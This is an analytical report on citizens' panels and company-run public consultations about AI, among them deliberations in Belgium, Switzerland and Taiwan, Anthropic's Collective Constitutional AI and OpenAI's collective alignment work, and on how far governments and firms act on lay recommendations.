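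Even a more careful draw from the 177 volunteers could not have corrected for the 6,266 people who never answered the questionnaire. The organisers suspect that the technical subject discouraged people who felt they knew little about AI. Of those who did answer, 63%, or about 462 people, were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. The share among everyone contacted could range from about 7%, if none of the non-respondents shared this concern, to 96%, if all of them did, though it is unlikely to be near either extreme.

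The members also voted regularly in Swiss referendums, and few were unemployed. The organisers had no targets for opinions about AI, so the assembly may have had too few people who avoid AI or don't care about it.

### The Swiss proposals

Marcel Salathé, a professor at EPFL's AI centre, introduced the members to AI on the first day and spoke again on the second. They also met two members of the national parliament and heard from Olga Baranova of the organisation CH++. The members then identified eight groups of issues, reduced these to five, and voted on the final proposals.

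The assembly produced 20 proposals. It asked for a federal office for AI, a tax or levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, and an independent body to audit whether AI users and providers follow ethical standards. It also wanted a label for work made by humans and a task force against cybercrime.

One proposal requested secure funding for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient. EPFL had convened, hosted and partly funded the assembly, and had supplied its main speaker. The proposal may still have reflected the members' own views. In the survey, 57% of respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, and 10% trusted technology companies. After the assembly, members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11 on average, but they could judge only the speakers they had heard, so the rating does not show that the selection of speakers was balanced.

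Members finished with a more favourable opinion of AI, as in Belgium. The same result at two separately organised panels suggests that learning about AI in this setting makes people more comfortable with it. Members may have corrected mistaken fears, or both sets of organisers may have given more time to useful applications than to dangers.

### Taiwan: an afternoon of online deliberation

On 23 March 2024 Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs held an online deliberative poll on false information and AI. The ministry worked with a Taiwanese university and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which has also run forums with Meta. It published the results in *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*.

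The organisers sent 200,000 text messages to random mobile numbers and received 1,760 valid replies (0.9%). In one afternoon, 447 participants in 44 small groups watched short videos, discussed the options and put questions to experts. Liu (2024), in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, reports that 436 people completed surveys before and after the event.

Despite its size, the sample was not very representative. About 88% of participants had at least a college degree. The organisers wanted 53.6% of participants to be people who needed a computer or the internet at work, in line with the national workforce, but 92.7% were. They weighted the results by sex, age and region, which would not correct either imbalance.

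Participants supported strict rules for large online platforms, though usually a little less after the discussion.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Large fines for platforms that misuse AI and harm information integrity | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| Suspending AI systems that break the standards until someone reviews and corrects them | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Requiring users to label AI-generated content | 92.2% | 89.7% |
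| Making platforms disclose their algorithms | 83.1% | 55.6% |

The large drop in support for disclosing algorithms suggests that participants took the objections seriously. The poll did not settle whether platforms or the government should take the lead in protecting information integrity. About 85% said platforms should have the main responsibility, and 86% said the government should, so many people must have agreed with both statements.

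Deliberation also had a different effect from the one in Belgium, which shows that learning about AI does not always make people less worried about it. The share of participants who expected AI to have a positive impact on their daily lives rose by 9.3 percentage points, but the share who expected a negative impact rose by 18.8 points.

### Did the Taiwanese poll produce a law?

Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, has presented the event as a direct cause of legislation. Tang said in one speech that more than 85% of participants were happy with a bundle of policies and that the rest could live with it, adding, "So, it became law". Tang also claimed that this sign of public will "convinced the parliament". Elsewhere, Tang identified the laws as the Digital Signature Act and the Anti-Fraud Act, passed in May and July 2024 respectively.

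The order of events supports only part of this account:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | The cabinet adopts a strategy against fraud |
| May 2023 | The cabinet issues an upgraded version |
| 7 March 2024 | Tang asks for quick passage of amendments on electronic signatures |
| 23 March 2024 | The ministry holds the deliberative poll |
| 9 May 2024 | The cabinet approves the anti-fraud bill |
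| July 2024 | The legislature passes the bill |

Tang was already urging legislators to pass the electronic signature amendments 16 days before the poll, according to the Taipei Times (2024), so the amendments can't have originated in it. The poll could at most have helped them pass.

The case that the poll influenced the Anti-Fraud Act is stronger, because the cabinet approved the bill seven weeks after the poll. The bill also required advertisers to disclose deepfakes, which fits participants' support for labels. But Taiwan's Ministry of Justice dates the government's anti-fraud strategy to 2022, and the bill went well beyond what participants had discussed. The Taipei Times (2024) reported in May that it included longer prison sentences for fraud and required foreign platforms to appoint a legal representative in Taiwan. *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*,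 from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, lists four questions, none of them specifically about fraud.

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs made a more modest claim than its minister. After the event, it said in *The moda hosts online citizens' deliberative assembly for utilizing AI* that the results would serve as "references" for AI policy. In a later report, it said only that the event would "correspond to" the cabinet's draft. That report gives separate percentages for each proposal and does not report a vote on a bundle of proposals.

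The legislature had other reasons to act. An opposition legislator said in March 2024 that fraud cases had increased by about 30% in a year, and the Taipei Times (2024) took the bills' rapid passage as a sign of consensus and widespread public anger about fraud. The poll may have helped the ministry show that voters would support strict rules for platforms. Showing that the poll changed the law would require finding provisions that were added to the draft after 23 March because of its result.

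The Act took effect on 31 July 2024 (Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, *The Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Regulation of Internet Advertising Platforms*, 2024). Tang cites official figures showing that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94%, and regards the problem as almost solved. However, Digital Watch's *Taiwan targets Facebook scam ads with new penalties* reports that scams overall cost Taiwanese victims NT$400 million ($13 million) a day, with 70% of losses linked to Facebook, and that the ministry planned to penalise Meta. Both accounts could be correct, since deepfake advertisements are only one type of scam.

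The ministry did follow up on one result quickly. On 17 April it met international technology companies to discuss detecting AI-generated content and submitting their language models to a government evaluation centre. The companies reacted positively, but this did not oblige them to submit anything.

### What the panels said about autonomy and control

The Belgian, Swiss and Taiwanese organisers did not ask about catastrophic risk or how dangerous a model would have to be before a government should stop it, but some of their panels' answers are still relevant.

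The Taiwanese proposal to suspend AI systems comes closest to a threshold because it specifies what should happen when a system breaks a standard. However, the standard concerned false information, and participants did not set it. A similar rule for frontier AI would need a test for dangerous capabilities and a result that would trigger suspension.

The Belgian panel made a judgement about risk tolerance when it asked for stricter treatment of deepfakes, but it chose between existing legal categories and did not state an acceptable level of harm. It also wanted the EU to have the power to remove AI systems from the European market if companies misused them or broke the rules. It called for global agreements on AI and cited those on nuclear weapons and landmines as precedents.

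The Belgian members wanted a "human in the loop" when AI is used to make decisions. They thought people should be involved throughout the process, especially in high-risk decisions such as medical diagnoses, and that AI should never prescribe medicines by itself. They were less strict about defence, where they could accept a machine's decision if humans had intervened at the input stage and controlled the data it used.

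The foreign ministry's website summarises this as a demand that a human always take part in the decision, especially when the military chooses bombing targets. The panel's wording could allow an officer to set up a weapon and check its data without approving each target. A government writing a rule would have to choose between these interpretations without the panel's help, because the panel had already dispersed.

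The Swiss members said they did not want AI to make decisions in their place, and called for limits on the "autonomous decision-making capacity" of AI systems. Both statements appear in the preamble to their report, which the organisers based on remarks made at the end of the assembly. None of the 20 proposals specifies which decisions AI should not make or who would enforce a limit.

Loss of control over AI was also missing from the five issues the Swiss assembly chose, although it worried most of the survey respondents. The members had four days, selected their own priorities, and heard introductory talks mainly on how AI developed, the resources it needs, data security and regulation. To get a panel's judgement on loss of control, a convenor would need to ask for it directly and invite witnesses who study the subject.

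## Public deliberations run for AI companies

The panels in Belgium, Switzerland and Taiwan mostly gave advice that only governments could carry out. An AI company can act on public advice more quickly because it decides how its own products behave. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have all consulted members of the public since 2022. They mostly asked how a platform or chatbot should behave, and none asked participants how much danger from frontier AI they would accept.

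### Meta's Community Forums

Meta lists five public deliberations, which it calls Community Forums. The first was a pilot on climate misinformation, and Meta ran the other four with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which also worked on the Taiwanese poll.

| Date | Subject | Countries | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Climate misinformation | Brazil, France, India, Nigeria, United States | 257 |
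| December 2022 | Bullying and harassment in virtual reality | 32 countries | 6,488 |
| October 2023 | Principles for generative AI | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 |
| October 2024 | Personalised AI agents | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 |
| November 2025 | Uses of AI agents | India, United States | 503 |

Generative AI produces text or images, and an AI agent carries out tasks for a user with some independence.

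The forums with Stanford are deliberative polls. Participants talk online in software-moderated groups of eight to ten and put their questions to industry experts. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* reports participants' opinions before and after deliberation for each of the four countries in the 2023 forum.

In the 2022 forum on virtual reality, Meta asked how far platform owners such as itself were responsible for protecting people from bullying and harassment. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) describes the forum as probably the largest deliberative exercise ever. It had 6,488 participants from 32 countries, an average of about 200 per country. A simple random sample of 200 has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the forum measured opinion across the whole group much more precisely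 than in any one country.

Before the 2022 forum, Meta called the participants' recommendations "non-binding" in *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022) and promised to respond publicly and explain any action it would take. Meta later said the forum had played a "direct role" in its decision to add mute assist, a tool that detects speech automatically, to its virtual reality platform, Horizon. Meta's overview of the five forums, updated in March 2026, mentions no other specific product change.

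Even this link is uncertain, because mute assist works in public virtual worlds, whereas Meta says it chose to focus the forum on closed ones. Participants' views on closed worlds may have influenced what Meta did in public ones, but the company might have built the tool anyway. Mute assist is also optional for people who create virtual worlds, so Meta gave up little by adopting it.

### A constitution written by 1,000 Americans

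Anthropic has trained Claude partly with Constitutional AI. In this method, the developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution, with entries such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive." A grader model compares two responses to a prompt and picks the one that fits a principle better. The developer then uses these choices to train the final model.

In 2023 Anthropic employees wrote Claude's constitution. That year the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into technology, tested what would happen if members of the public supplied the principles instead. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

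A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population on age, gender, income and region. It admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because participants in earlier, unfiltered trials had submitted off-topic statements. The filter made the statements easier to use but excluded people who might be affected by AI without taking an interest in it.

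Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's statements. They had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing principles. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. The published average of 34 per person matches the number of votes per statement. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and requests that this kind of training could not meet, which left 275 statements.

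Polis sorted the participants by their voting patterns and found two groups. Huang and colleagues scored each statement by multiplying the estimated levels of agreement in the two groups:

group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Suppose group A contains three quarters of the participants and group B the rest. If 98% of A and 40% of B agree with a statement, 83.5% of all participants support it, but its score is 0.98 × 0.40 ≈ 0.39. A statement with 86% support in each group scores about 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would enter the constitution.

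This rule stops a large group from imposing its views on a small one, but it also removes the questions that divide people. Neither a statement that AI should put the common good before individual rights nor one that it should do roughly the opposite had enough support in both groups. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between the principles they did accept. A risk tolerance is a trade-off between danger and benefit, so a panel that used this rule might accept many principles without agreeing on a limit.

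### How the two constitutions compared

The researchers set the cut-off of 0.723 to match the number of separate ideas in Anthropic's own constitution. They counted 95 and accepted the highest-scoring public statements until they had as many, because they feared that training might fail with a very different document. Merging similar statements left 75 principles, compared with Anthropic's 58.

The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, clear answers and accessibility for people with disabilities. It also tended to describe what a model should do, while Anthropic's employees focused more on what it should avoid.

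Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) prints both lists. The public version includes principles against threatening humanity and against controlling or ruling people. Anthropic's employees gave the subject more space, and the last 15 of their 58 principles mostly concern risks to humanity and an AI system's own goals, including any desire for power, self-preservation or self-replication. But both lists only help a model choose between two responses, for example by preferring the less dangerous one. They don't define when a model is too dangerous to release.

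Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. Huang and colleagues report these results:

| Measure | Model with public constitution | Model with Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo score) | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo score) | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

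Elo scores rate competitors by how often they win. Here, people talked to two models at once and chose the response they preferred. A 22-point lead means that people preferred the model's response about 53% of the time.

Huang and colleagues describe the difference in harmlessness as barely statistically significant, but Anthropic's post about the experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI*, reports no significant difference. The direction of the difference is also unclear, because Huang and colleagues call the measure "harmlessness" in their text but "harmfulness" in their table.

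The models differed more clearly on social bias. One test measures whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question contains too little information to answer. The model with the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, including age, religion and disability. It was also more likely to answer controversial questions that evidence could settle. For example, it explained why scientists believe the moon landing was real, while the other model refused.

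The experiment shows that a different set of principles can measurably change a model without making it less capable. The researchers had no direct way to measure how faithfully either model followed its constitution. Anthropic thinks it was probably a mistake to train both models on the same prompts, since some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to those prompts.

Anthropic calls the exercise an "online deliberation process", but it was not a consensus conference because participants heard no experts and could not discuss the statements with each other. Huang and colleagues accept that such discussion could have produced more considered views.

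### How Americans ranked AI risks for OpenAI

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project asked another 1,000 Americans what they considered most important for making AI safe. Its *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) calls OpenAI a "committed audience" for the exercise, which meant OpenAI would join a discussion with participants, consider the report and respond to it.

Participants repeatedly saw two statements and chose the one they preferred, and they could also submit their own. The final pool had 136 statements, 92 written by the organisers and 44 by participants. The organisers ranked them by wins and losses, and the top five all came from participants. The highest-ranked statement was a concern that people would rely too much on something they did not understand, and the lowest-ranked was a call to end regulation.

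The organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories. Oversight, public understanding and governance came first, followed by misuse. The category for advanced AI, which included systems "taking over", came sixth. The Collective Intelligence Project concluded that people cared more about good governance than about any specific risk.

The voting method may have contributed to this result. Broad statements have an advantage in such contests because few people object to them. The fourth-place statement, for example, was simply that AI should help people and not hurt them. A ranking also cannot establish a risk tolerance, because someone who ranks misuse above an AI takeover may find both risks acceptable, or neither.

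Six participants later discussed their concerns with OpenAI. In its written response, the company agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and pointed to work it had already begun on AI literacy and on tracing where content comes from. It said it supported research in line with the recommendations but promised no specific changes.

### From OpenAI's grants to its rules for models

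OpenAI also paid outside teams to design ways of consulting the public. Its *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten $100,000 grants for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow, within the limits set by law. Almost 1,000 teams applied.

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes several problems that the ten winning teams had. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and most had serious difficulty reaching people with poor internet access. Many found that opinions changed often, even from one day to the next. If views on acceptable risk are equally unstable, a convenor would need to ask a panel the question more than once before relying on its figure.

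One team looked for guidelines that would appeal to people with different political views. Every guideline its US participants produced, including those on vaccine information, had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. But in each session, a majority vote would have overruled a few people who strongly opposed any restriction on the questions an AI assistant could answer.

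In January 2024 OpenAI said it would set up a team to build public input into its models. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a later exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English. Participants ranked four possible responses to each of several prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI wanted to compare their preferences with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

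Participants ranked responses without reviewing the Model Spec. OpenAI had an AI model rank the same responses according to the document, and participants agreed with this model about 80% of the time. OpenAI warns that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the document. The 80% figure may therefore overstate how far participants agreed with the written rules.

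The disagreements mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers turned them into proposed changes. OpenAI reviewed these internally, then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company changed its guidance on political content for a broad audience, but did not adopt proposals on erotica or on political content tailored to particular groups.

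This is a clearer case of a company acting on public input than Meta's mute assist, because OpenAI started from specific disagreements and traced them to changes in its rules. But OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

### Who chose the questions

One criticism of these exercises is that the companies choose the questions and make the final decisions. The companies' own statements largely support the claim that they choose the questions. Meta selects topics that it considers significant, difficult and broad. In 2024 it asked how AI agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences", which left little room to ask whether they should provide them. OpenAI selected the prompts for its 2025 exercise.

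Participants had more freedom in the Collective Intelligence Project's two exercises, because they could submit their own statements, but the organisers still decided which statements others could vote on. In the risk ranking, they removed the statement that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL" on the grounds that nobody could act on it. OpenAI could have stopped its own AI development, though not everyone else's. A lay panel on risk tolerance would need to be free to conclude that no benefit justified a particular danger, as most of the South Australian jurors did.

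A company has some good reasons to narrow the question. A vague question produces vague advice, as happened in Belgium, and Anthropic could not train a model on a demand that its method had no way to meet. But a company can cite the same reasons to remove an option it dislikes. An independent organiser could decide which options were feasible and publish the ones it rejected.

### Who kept the decision

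The companies also kept the final decision for themselves. Meta called its participants' recommendations non-binding, OpenAI promised to consider and respond to the risk ranking, and Anthropic presented its public constitution as an experiment. None of them made a promise like Moon's to respect the South Korean panel's recommendation.

OpenAI says it keeps control because participants judged individual responses and did not have to consider wider dangers, such as someone using a permissive rule to manipulate people on a large scale. It also said it would be less likely to change rules that rank higher in the order of instructions its models follow. This caution is reasonable after a survey of isolated examples, but OpenAI designed the survey. It could have briefed participants on the wider dangers and asked them to weigh those too.

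In August 2026, the political theorist Hélène Landemore assessed all three companies in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She designs citizens' assemblies and advised OpenAI's grants programme, so she knows the field well but also has an interest in expanding it. She mainly criticises the companies for not following up on promising trials. She writes that Anthropic lacks "the will to use" what it learned, and that OpenAI's programme never came close to what the company's reach could support. She also wants Meta to replace its occasional forums with a permanent institution.

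Landemore does not object to companies running such exercises, and proposes that they start a global consultation because they can reach so many people. She cites the lower bias of Anthropic's experimental model as evidence that public input can improve a model. The result gives her claim some support, but it comes from one pair of small models that scored nearly the same on most other measures.

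Her strongest example is the new constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026. According to Landemore, a small team inside the company wrote it after consulting the model and a few outside experts, but not the public. Anthropic could have asked Claude users about a draft. In 2025 it had used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 of them in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped it would do for them, though they were not a random sample of the public.

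In *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, Gardels sees a good sign in a remark by Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's new chief global affairs officer, that "democracies must set the terms on which this technology advances". Cuéllar had helped design Engaged California, a state platform for public deliberation. His remark does not commit Anthropic to letting the public write or approve Claude's next constitution.

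## How much authority lay panels have held

Most governments that convened lay panels kept the final decision for themselves, just as the AI companies did. They differed in how far they committed themselves beforehand. Their commitments fall into four grades of authority:

- Informing debate: the panel publishes its views, and nobody has to respond.
- Answered advice: the convenor has to consider the recommendations and reply, but may refuse them.
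- Promised advice: the convenor says in advance that it will follow the result. The promise is political, and no court would enforce it.
- Binding decision: the panel's decision has legal force, like the verdict of a trial jury.

The OECD recommends that authorities publicly commit to "responding to or acting on" a panel's recommendations in good time. An authority could meet this standard by promising only to reply or by promising to act, which are very different commitments. People who propose citizens' assemblies on AI often cite two from France and Ireland that dealt with other subjects. The French president appeared to promise more than the Irish parliament did, but the Irish assembly's main recommendation had a much clearer effect.

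### France: 149 proposals "without a filter"

President Emmanuel Macron announced the French Citizens' Convention on Climate in April 2019, after months of "yellow vest" protests that had begun over a fuel tax. He asked 150 people chosen by lottery how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% between 1990 and 2030, in a spirit of social justice. The convention's organiser, the CESE (France's economic, social and environmental advisory council), says they worked for more than eight months.

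Lawyers helped the members of France's Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat draft their proposals so that parliament could debate the texts directly. On 21 June 2020 the members approved a report with 149 proposals, with 95% of valid votes in favour (Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat, 2020). In a poll that month cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2020), seven in ten French people had heard of the proposals.

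According to *Citizen's Climate Convention*, an analysis by the French think tank Terra Nova, Macron promised to submit the "most successful" proposals from the Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat "without a filter" to a referendum or a vote in parliament, or to put them into effect by regulation. The convention's members took "without a filter" to mean that he would neither reword nor adapt the proposals.

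With this promise, Macron committed to act on proposed regulations, which the government could issue itself. For proposed laws, he committed only to put the members' text in front of people who could reject it. La Fabrique de la Cité, a think tank on cities, suggests that the government's presentation of the convention may have led members to think they had decision-making power.

Macron turned down three proposals when he met the members at the Élysée Palace on 29 June 2020. In September he also rejected their request for a moratorium on 5G mobile networks.

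### How many French proposals became law

*Citizen's panel slams French government response to reducing emissions* (2021) reported that the government said it had implemented 75 of the original 149 proposals by early 2021 and was implementing another 71. These 146 were all the proposals except the three Macron had rejected at the start, so the government recorded no further refusals. However, parliament had not yet debated the climate bill that was supposed to carry out many of the proposals.

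Others disputed this count. Réseau Action Climat, a network of environmental groups, listed 12 measures that the government considered partly or fully implemented but had left out of the 2021 budget bill, where the network thought they belonged. The network's *Récapitulatif des 12 mesures de la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* includes a proposal to encourage compostable packaging. In its comment on that proposal, the government cited €80 million to help municipalities meet their obligations on organic waste, a related but different measure.

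Deliberative Democracy Digest's *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* notes that the resulting bill left out the convention's boldest ideas, such as a ban on advertising polluting products and a tax on heavy vehicles.

Much of the disagreement is about how to count a proposal that the government changed. For example, the members asked for a compulsory label showing the carbon impact of products and services. According to a comparison by the Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat (2021), the bill made the label depend on an evaluation of trials. The members could fairly object that the government had not passed on their proposal unfiltered, even though it could fairly say that it was working on labelling.

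The members wanted a referendum on three proposals. Two would have amended the constitution, and the third would have made "ecocide", or severe damage to the environment, a crime. Mehr Demokratie's *Recommendations of the French Climate Assembly* puts the members' support for the constitutional changes at 76% and 85%. The government seemed ready to put only one proposal to a referendum, a clause on protecting biodiversity, and Macron later dropped that too. Some members regretted not requesting a referendum on more of their proposals.

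### The members' marks

The convention held its last meeting by video in February 2021 and graded the government out of ten. Members gave an average of 2.5 when asked how far the government's decisions would help France reach the 40% target. A press report carried by Modern Ghana gives the overall mark as 3.7, while Deliberative Democracy Digest gives it as 3. Marks by subject ranged from 3.4 for housing to 4.1 for governance.

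Only 119 of the original 150 citizens registered for the vote, and disappointed members may have been more likely to take part. But assuming all 119 voted, the average on the emissions question would still have been only about 4 if the other 31 had each given ten.

The members were not neutral judges of their own proposals, but their marks are good evidence that they had expected more. Moon's promise in South Korea covered a choice between two options, so anyone could see whether he had kept it. Macron's promise covered 149 proposals, so he could carry out some, weaken others and still claim to have kept it.

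### Ireland: from an assembly to a referendum

Since 1983 the Eighth Amendment to Ireland's constitution had given a fetus a right to life equal to the pregnant woman's, which ruled out abortion in almost all circumstances. In 2016 the Irish parliament set up a Citizens' Assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by Supreme Court judge Mary Laffoy, and made abortion its first subject.

Parliament did not promise to follow the assembly's recommendations, but its resolution required a parliamentary committee to examine each report and both houses to debate the committee's conclusions. The government then had to respond to every recommendation and give a timetable for any referendum needed for those it accepted. This is a strong form of answered advice because the resolution specified who had to answer and in what order.

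The assembly received 13,075 submissions on abortion, more than members could read, so the organisers gave them a random sample of 300, as Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė describe. Staff wrote the report with input from the members. A smaller group of members commented on it, and then the whole assembly checked it.

In April 2017, 64% of the members of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly who voted supported making abortion lawful for any reason, though they disagreed about how late in pregnancy it should be allowed. The parliamentary committee recommended repealing the Eighth Amendment and allowing abortion without restriction up to 12 weeks. On 25 May 2018, 66.4% of voters in a referendum voted to remove the amendment and let parliament legislate, and parliament passed a law that December.

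The similar percentages suggest that the assembly was a fair guide to public opinion, but the comparison is loose. A result of 64% among 99 people chosen at random would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and voters answered a different question from the assembly's.

Repeal campaigners had pressed for a referendum for years, so Ireland might have held one anyway. The assembly most likely helped by showing hesitant politicians that ordinary people who had heard both sides would accept a broad change. Its advice then had to get past the committee and the voters. The voters, who outnumbered assembly members by more than 20,000 to one, gave the change legal force.

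### How often authorities carry out recommendations

Most panels get far less attention than the famous ones in France and Ireland. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė tried to measure what usually happens, and found implementation data for 55 of the 282 processes the OECD had collected from its member countries.

| What the authority did | Share of the 55 cases |
|---|---|
| Carried out more than half of the recommendations | 76% |
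| Carried out all of them (included in the 76%) | 36% |
| Carried out none | 11% |

These figures are surprisingly high given the Danish and French experience, but they come from a favourable sample. The OECD counted only processes whose convenors had agreed to respond or act. Implementation is also known for only a fifth of the cases, and authorities have more reason to report that they carried out a panel's ideas than that they did not. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė say they need more data for a robust conclusion.

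They also looked at how authorities replied in about 100 cases. Officials discussed the recommendations with the panel face to face in 66% of them, and the authority replied publicly without meeting the panel in 42%.

Counts of accepted recommendations can be ambiguous. In 2014 the city of Melbourne asked 43 randomly selected residents to advise on a ten-year, A$5 billion plan. The OECD chapter says in one place that the council accepted ten of the panel's 11 recommendations (91%) and in another that it accepted 95% of the proposals. Both could be correct if some recommendations contained several proposals.

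### Which proposals governments adopt

In *Cherry-picking participation* (2017), Font, Smith and colleagues avoided some of these problems by following individual proposals. They took up to 20 from each of 39 local participation exercises held in three Spanish regions between 2007 and 2011. These included planning exercises, advisory councils and participatory budgets, in which residents decide how to spend part of a council's money. Most of the exercises did not choose participants by lottery, so the results apply to lay panels only by analogy.

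The researchers checked official documents and interviewed officials, politicians and participants to find out what had happened to the proposals at least three years later. Councils had fully implemented 35% of the 571 proposals with reliable information. They had changed or only partly carried out about half of the rest, and had rejected or dropped the others.

A statistical model then estimated how a proposal's features affected its chances:

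| Feature of the proposal | Chance of full implementation |
|---|---|
| Ruling politicians and the responsible officials both fully supported it | 46% |
| One or both did not | 17% |
| It fitted existing policy | 42% |
| It challenged existing policy | 26% |
| It came from a participatory budget | 51% |
| It came from another kind of exercise | 30% |

Expensive proposals were less likely to be implemented than cheap ones, and outside funding improved a proposal's chances. A council's wealth, size and previous experience of public participation made no significant difference. Proposals from better-run exercises, with facilitators, good information and outside experts, had a 45% chance of full implementation.

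Support inside the council had the strongest effect. This may be partly due to faulty memory, because officials interviewed years later could have misremembered supporting proposals they had carried out. But the results for cost and existing policy support the same conclusion. Font and colleagues conclude that councils cherry-pick proposals, and that many successful ones would probably have gone ahead even without a participation exercise.

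### Why uptake is not influence

Suppose a panel makes 20 recommendations to a ministry that was already planning to do ten of them. The ministry carries out those ten, adds two cheap ones it hadn't thought of, and rejects the other eight. It can report an uptake of 12 out of 20, or 60%. The panel has changed only two decisions, or 10%. In general:

influence = share of recommendations carried out − share that would have been carried out anyway

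Nobody can directly observe what share of proposals a government would have adopted without the panel, and uptake figures in effect treat that share as zero. They therefore overstate the panel's influence, most of all when the government picks what it already wanted, because it would have adopted nearly all of those proposals anyway. In the Spanish study, 78% of the proposals had full support from both politicians and officials. If the model's estimated probabilities of implementation held across the whole sample, about nine in ten of the fully implemented proposals would have come from this group.

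The 17% chance for proposals without full support is therefore a better guide to influence than the overall rate of 35%. Likewise, the South Korean reactor case is stronger evidence of influence than a long list of accepted recommendations would be, because Moon had publicly wanted the opposite of what the panel recommended.

The OECD chapter credits a 2014 citizens' jury on road safety in South Australia with helping to reduce fatal and serious injuries by 28% from a peak in 2012. The jury met two years after that peak, so it can't have caused any decline before then.

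Counting recommendations can also hide influence, because it gives minor and major changes the same weight and misses political effects. The South Australian nuclear jury gave the government nothing to implement, but its verdict made it easier for the opposition to abandon the waste store.

One way to check whether an authority followed a panel's advice is to ask the panel. After a citizens' jury on land use in Dakota County, in the United States, the county called the 24 jurors back to see how officials had interpreted their advice. They voted on whether the plan properly reflected it. Such a vote keeps an authority from being the only judge of its own compliance, though it doesn't measure the panel's influence.

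### The American telecommunications panel of 1997

The first Danish-style consensus conference in the United States had no effect on policy. In April 1997, 15 people from the Boston area met at Tufts University to discuss "Telecommunications and the Future of Democracy". No public authority had asked for their advice. Universities, a magazine, a foundation and the Loka Institute, which promotes public participation in science, organised the conference with some federal research money and a budget of about $64,000.

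Guston (1998), in *Evaluating the Impact of the First U.S. Citizens' Panel*, defined an "actual impact" as a change in a law, a budget, a regulation or another public decision. He and his students interviewed 37 people, including all but one of the panel members and most of the experts and organisers, and nobody could name such a change. This is strong evidence that the panel had no actual impact, because many of those interviewed had worked on the event and would have liked to report a success.

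The organisers mainly wanted to test whether the format would work in America. Staff briefed the panel on forthcoming legislation, but the members chose not to discuss it. Their statement covered internet access, education, online content and governance, a range that several interviewees thought too broad to be useful. Congress had passed a major telecommunications law the year before, and the decisions left for regulators were much more detailed.

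The panel's connections to government were weak. A congressman's aide and an official from a federal telecommunications agency took part, but neither could make decisions. Three congressional staff members received the final report. None told Guston they had learned anything about telecommunications from it, and none had passed it beyond their own office.

The organisers also had to leave out the joint cross-examination of the experts, which Sclove, in *Telecommunications and the future of democracy*, calls a key part of the Danish method. Many experts couldn't stay for the whole event, and there was too little money to pay them to.

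The panel did affect its members. All 14 members interviewed had followed the subject since, and nine said they had learned something about how policy is made. Twelve thought such panels could help rebuild trust in government, but some added that the government would have to listen. Only four felt more able to influence public decisions.

### Permanent councils in East Belgium and Paris

A one-off panel breaks up after it reports, and its members then have little power to insist on a reply. Some authorities have created permanent bodies instead. The OECD counted 22 such arrangements in 2020 and 41 in 2023, mostly at local or regional level.

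The parliament of Belgium's German-speaking Community, often called East Belgium, set up a permanent system of citizens' assemblies by decree in 2019. A citizens' council of 24 people serving 18-month terms picks subjects and calls assemblies of 25 to 50 people chosen by lottery. Česnulaitytė, in *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, notes that such permanent bodies can choose their own topics as well as take suggestions from citizens or the government. The council can therefore take up awkward questions that politicians choose not to raise.

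The decree requires parliament to discuss an assembly's recommendations in public with the assembly's members, though the recommendations are not legally binding. The responsible committee and minister must say whether and how they will act on each recommendation, give reasons for any refusal, and later report on progress.

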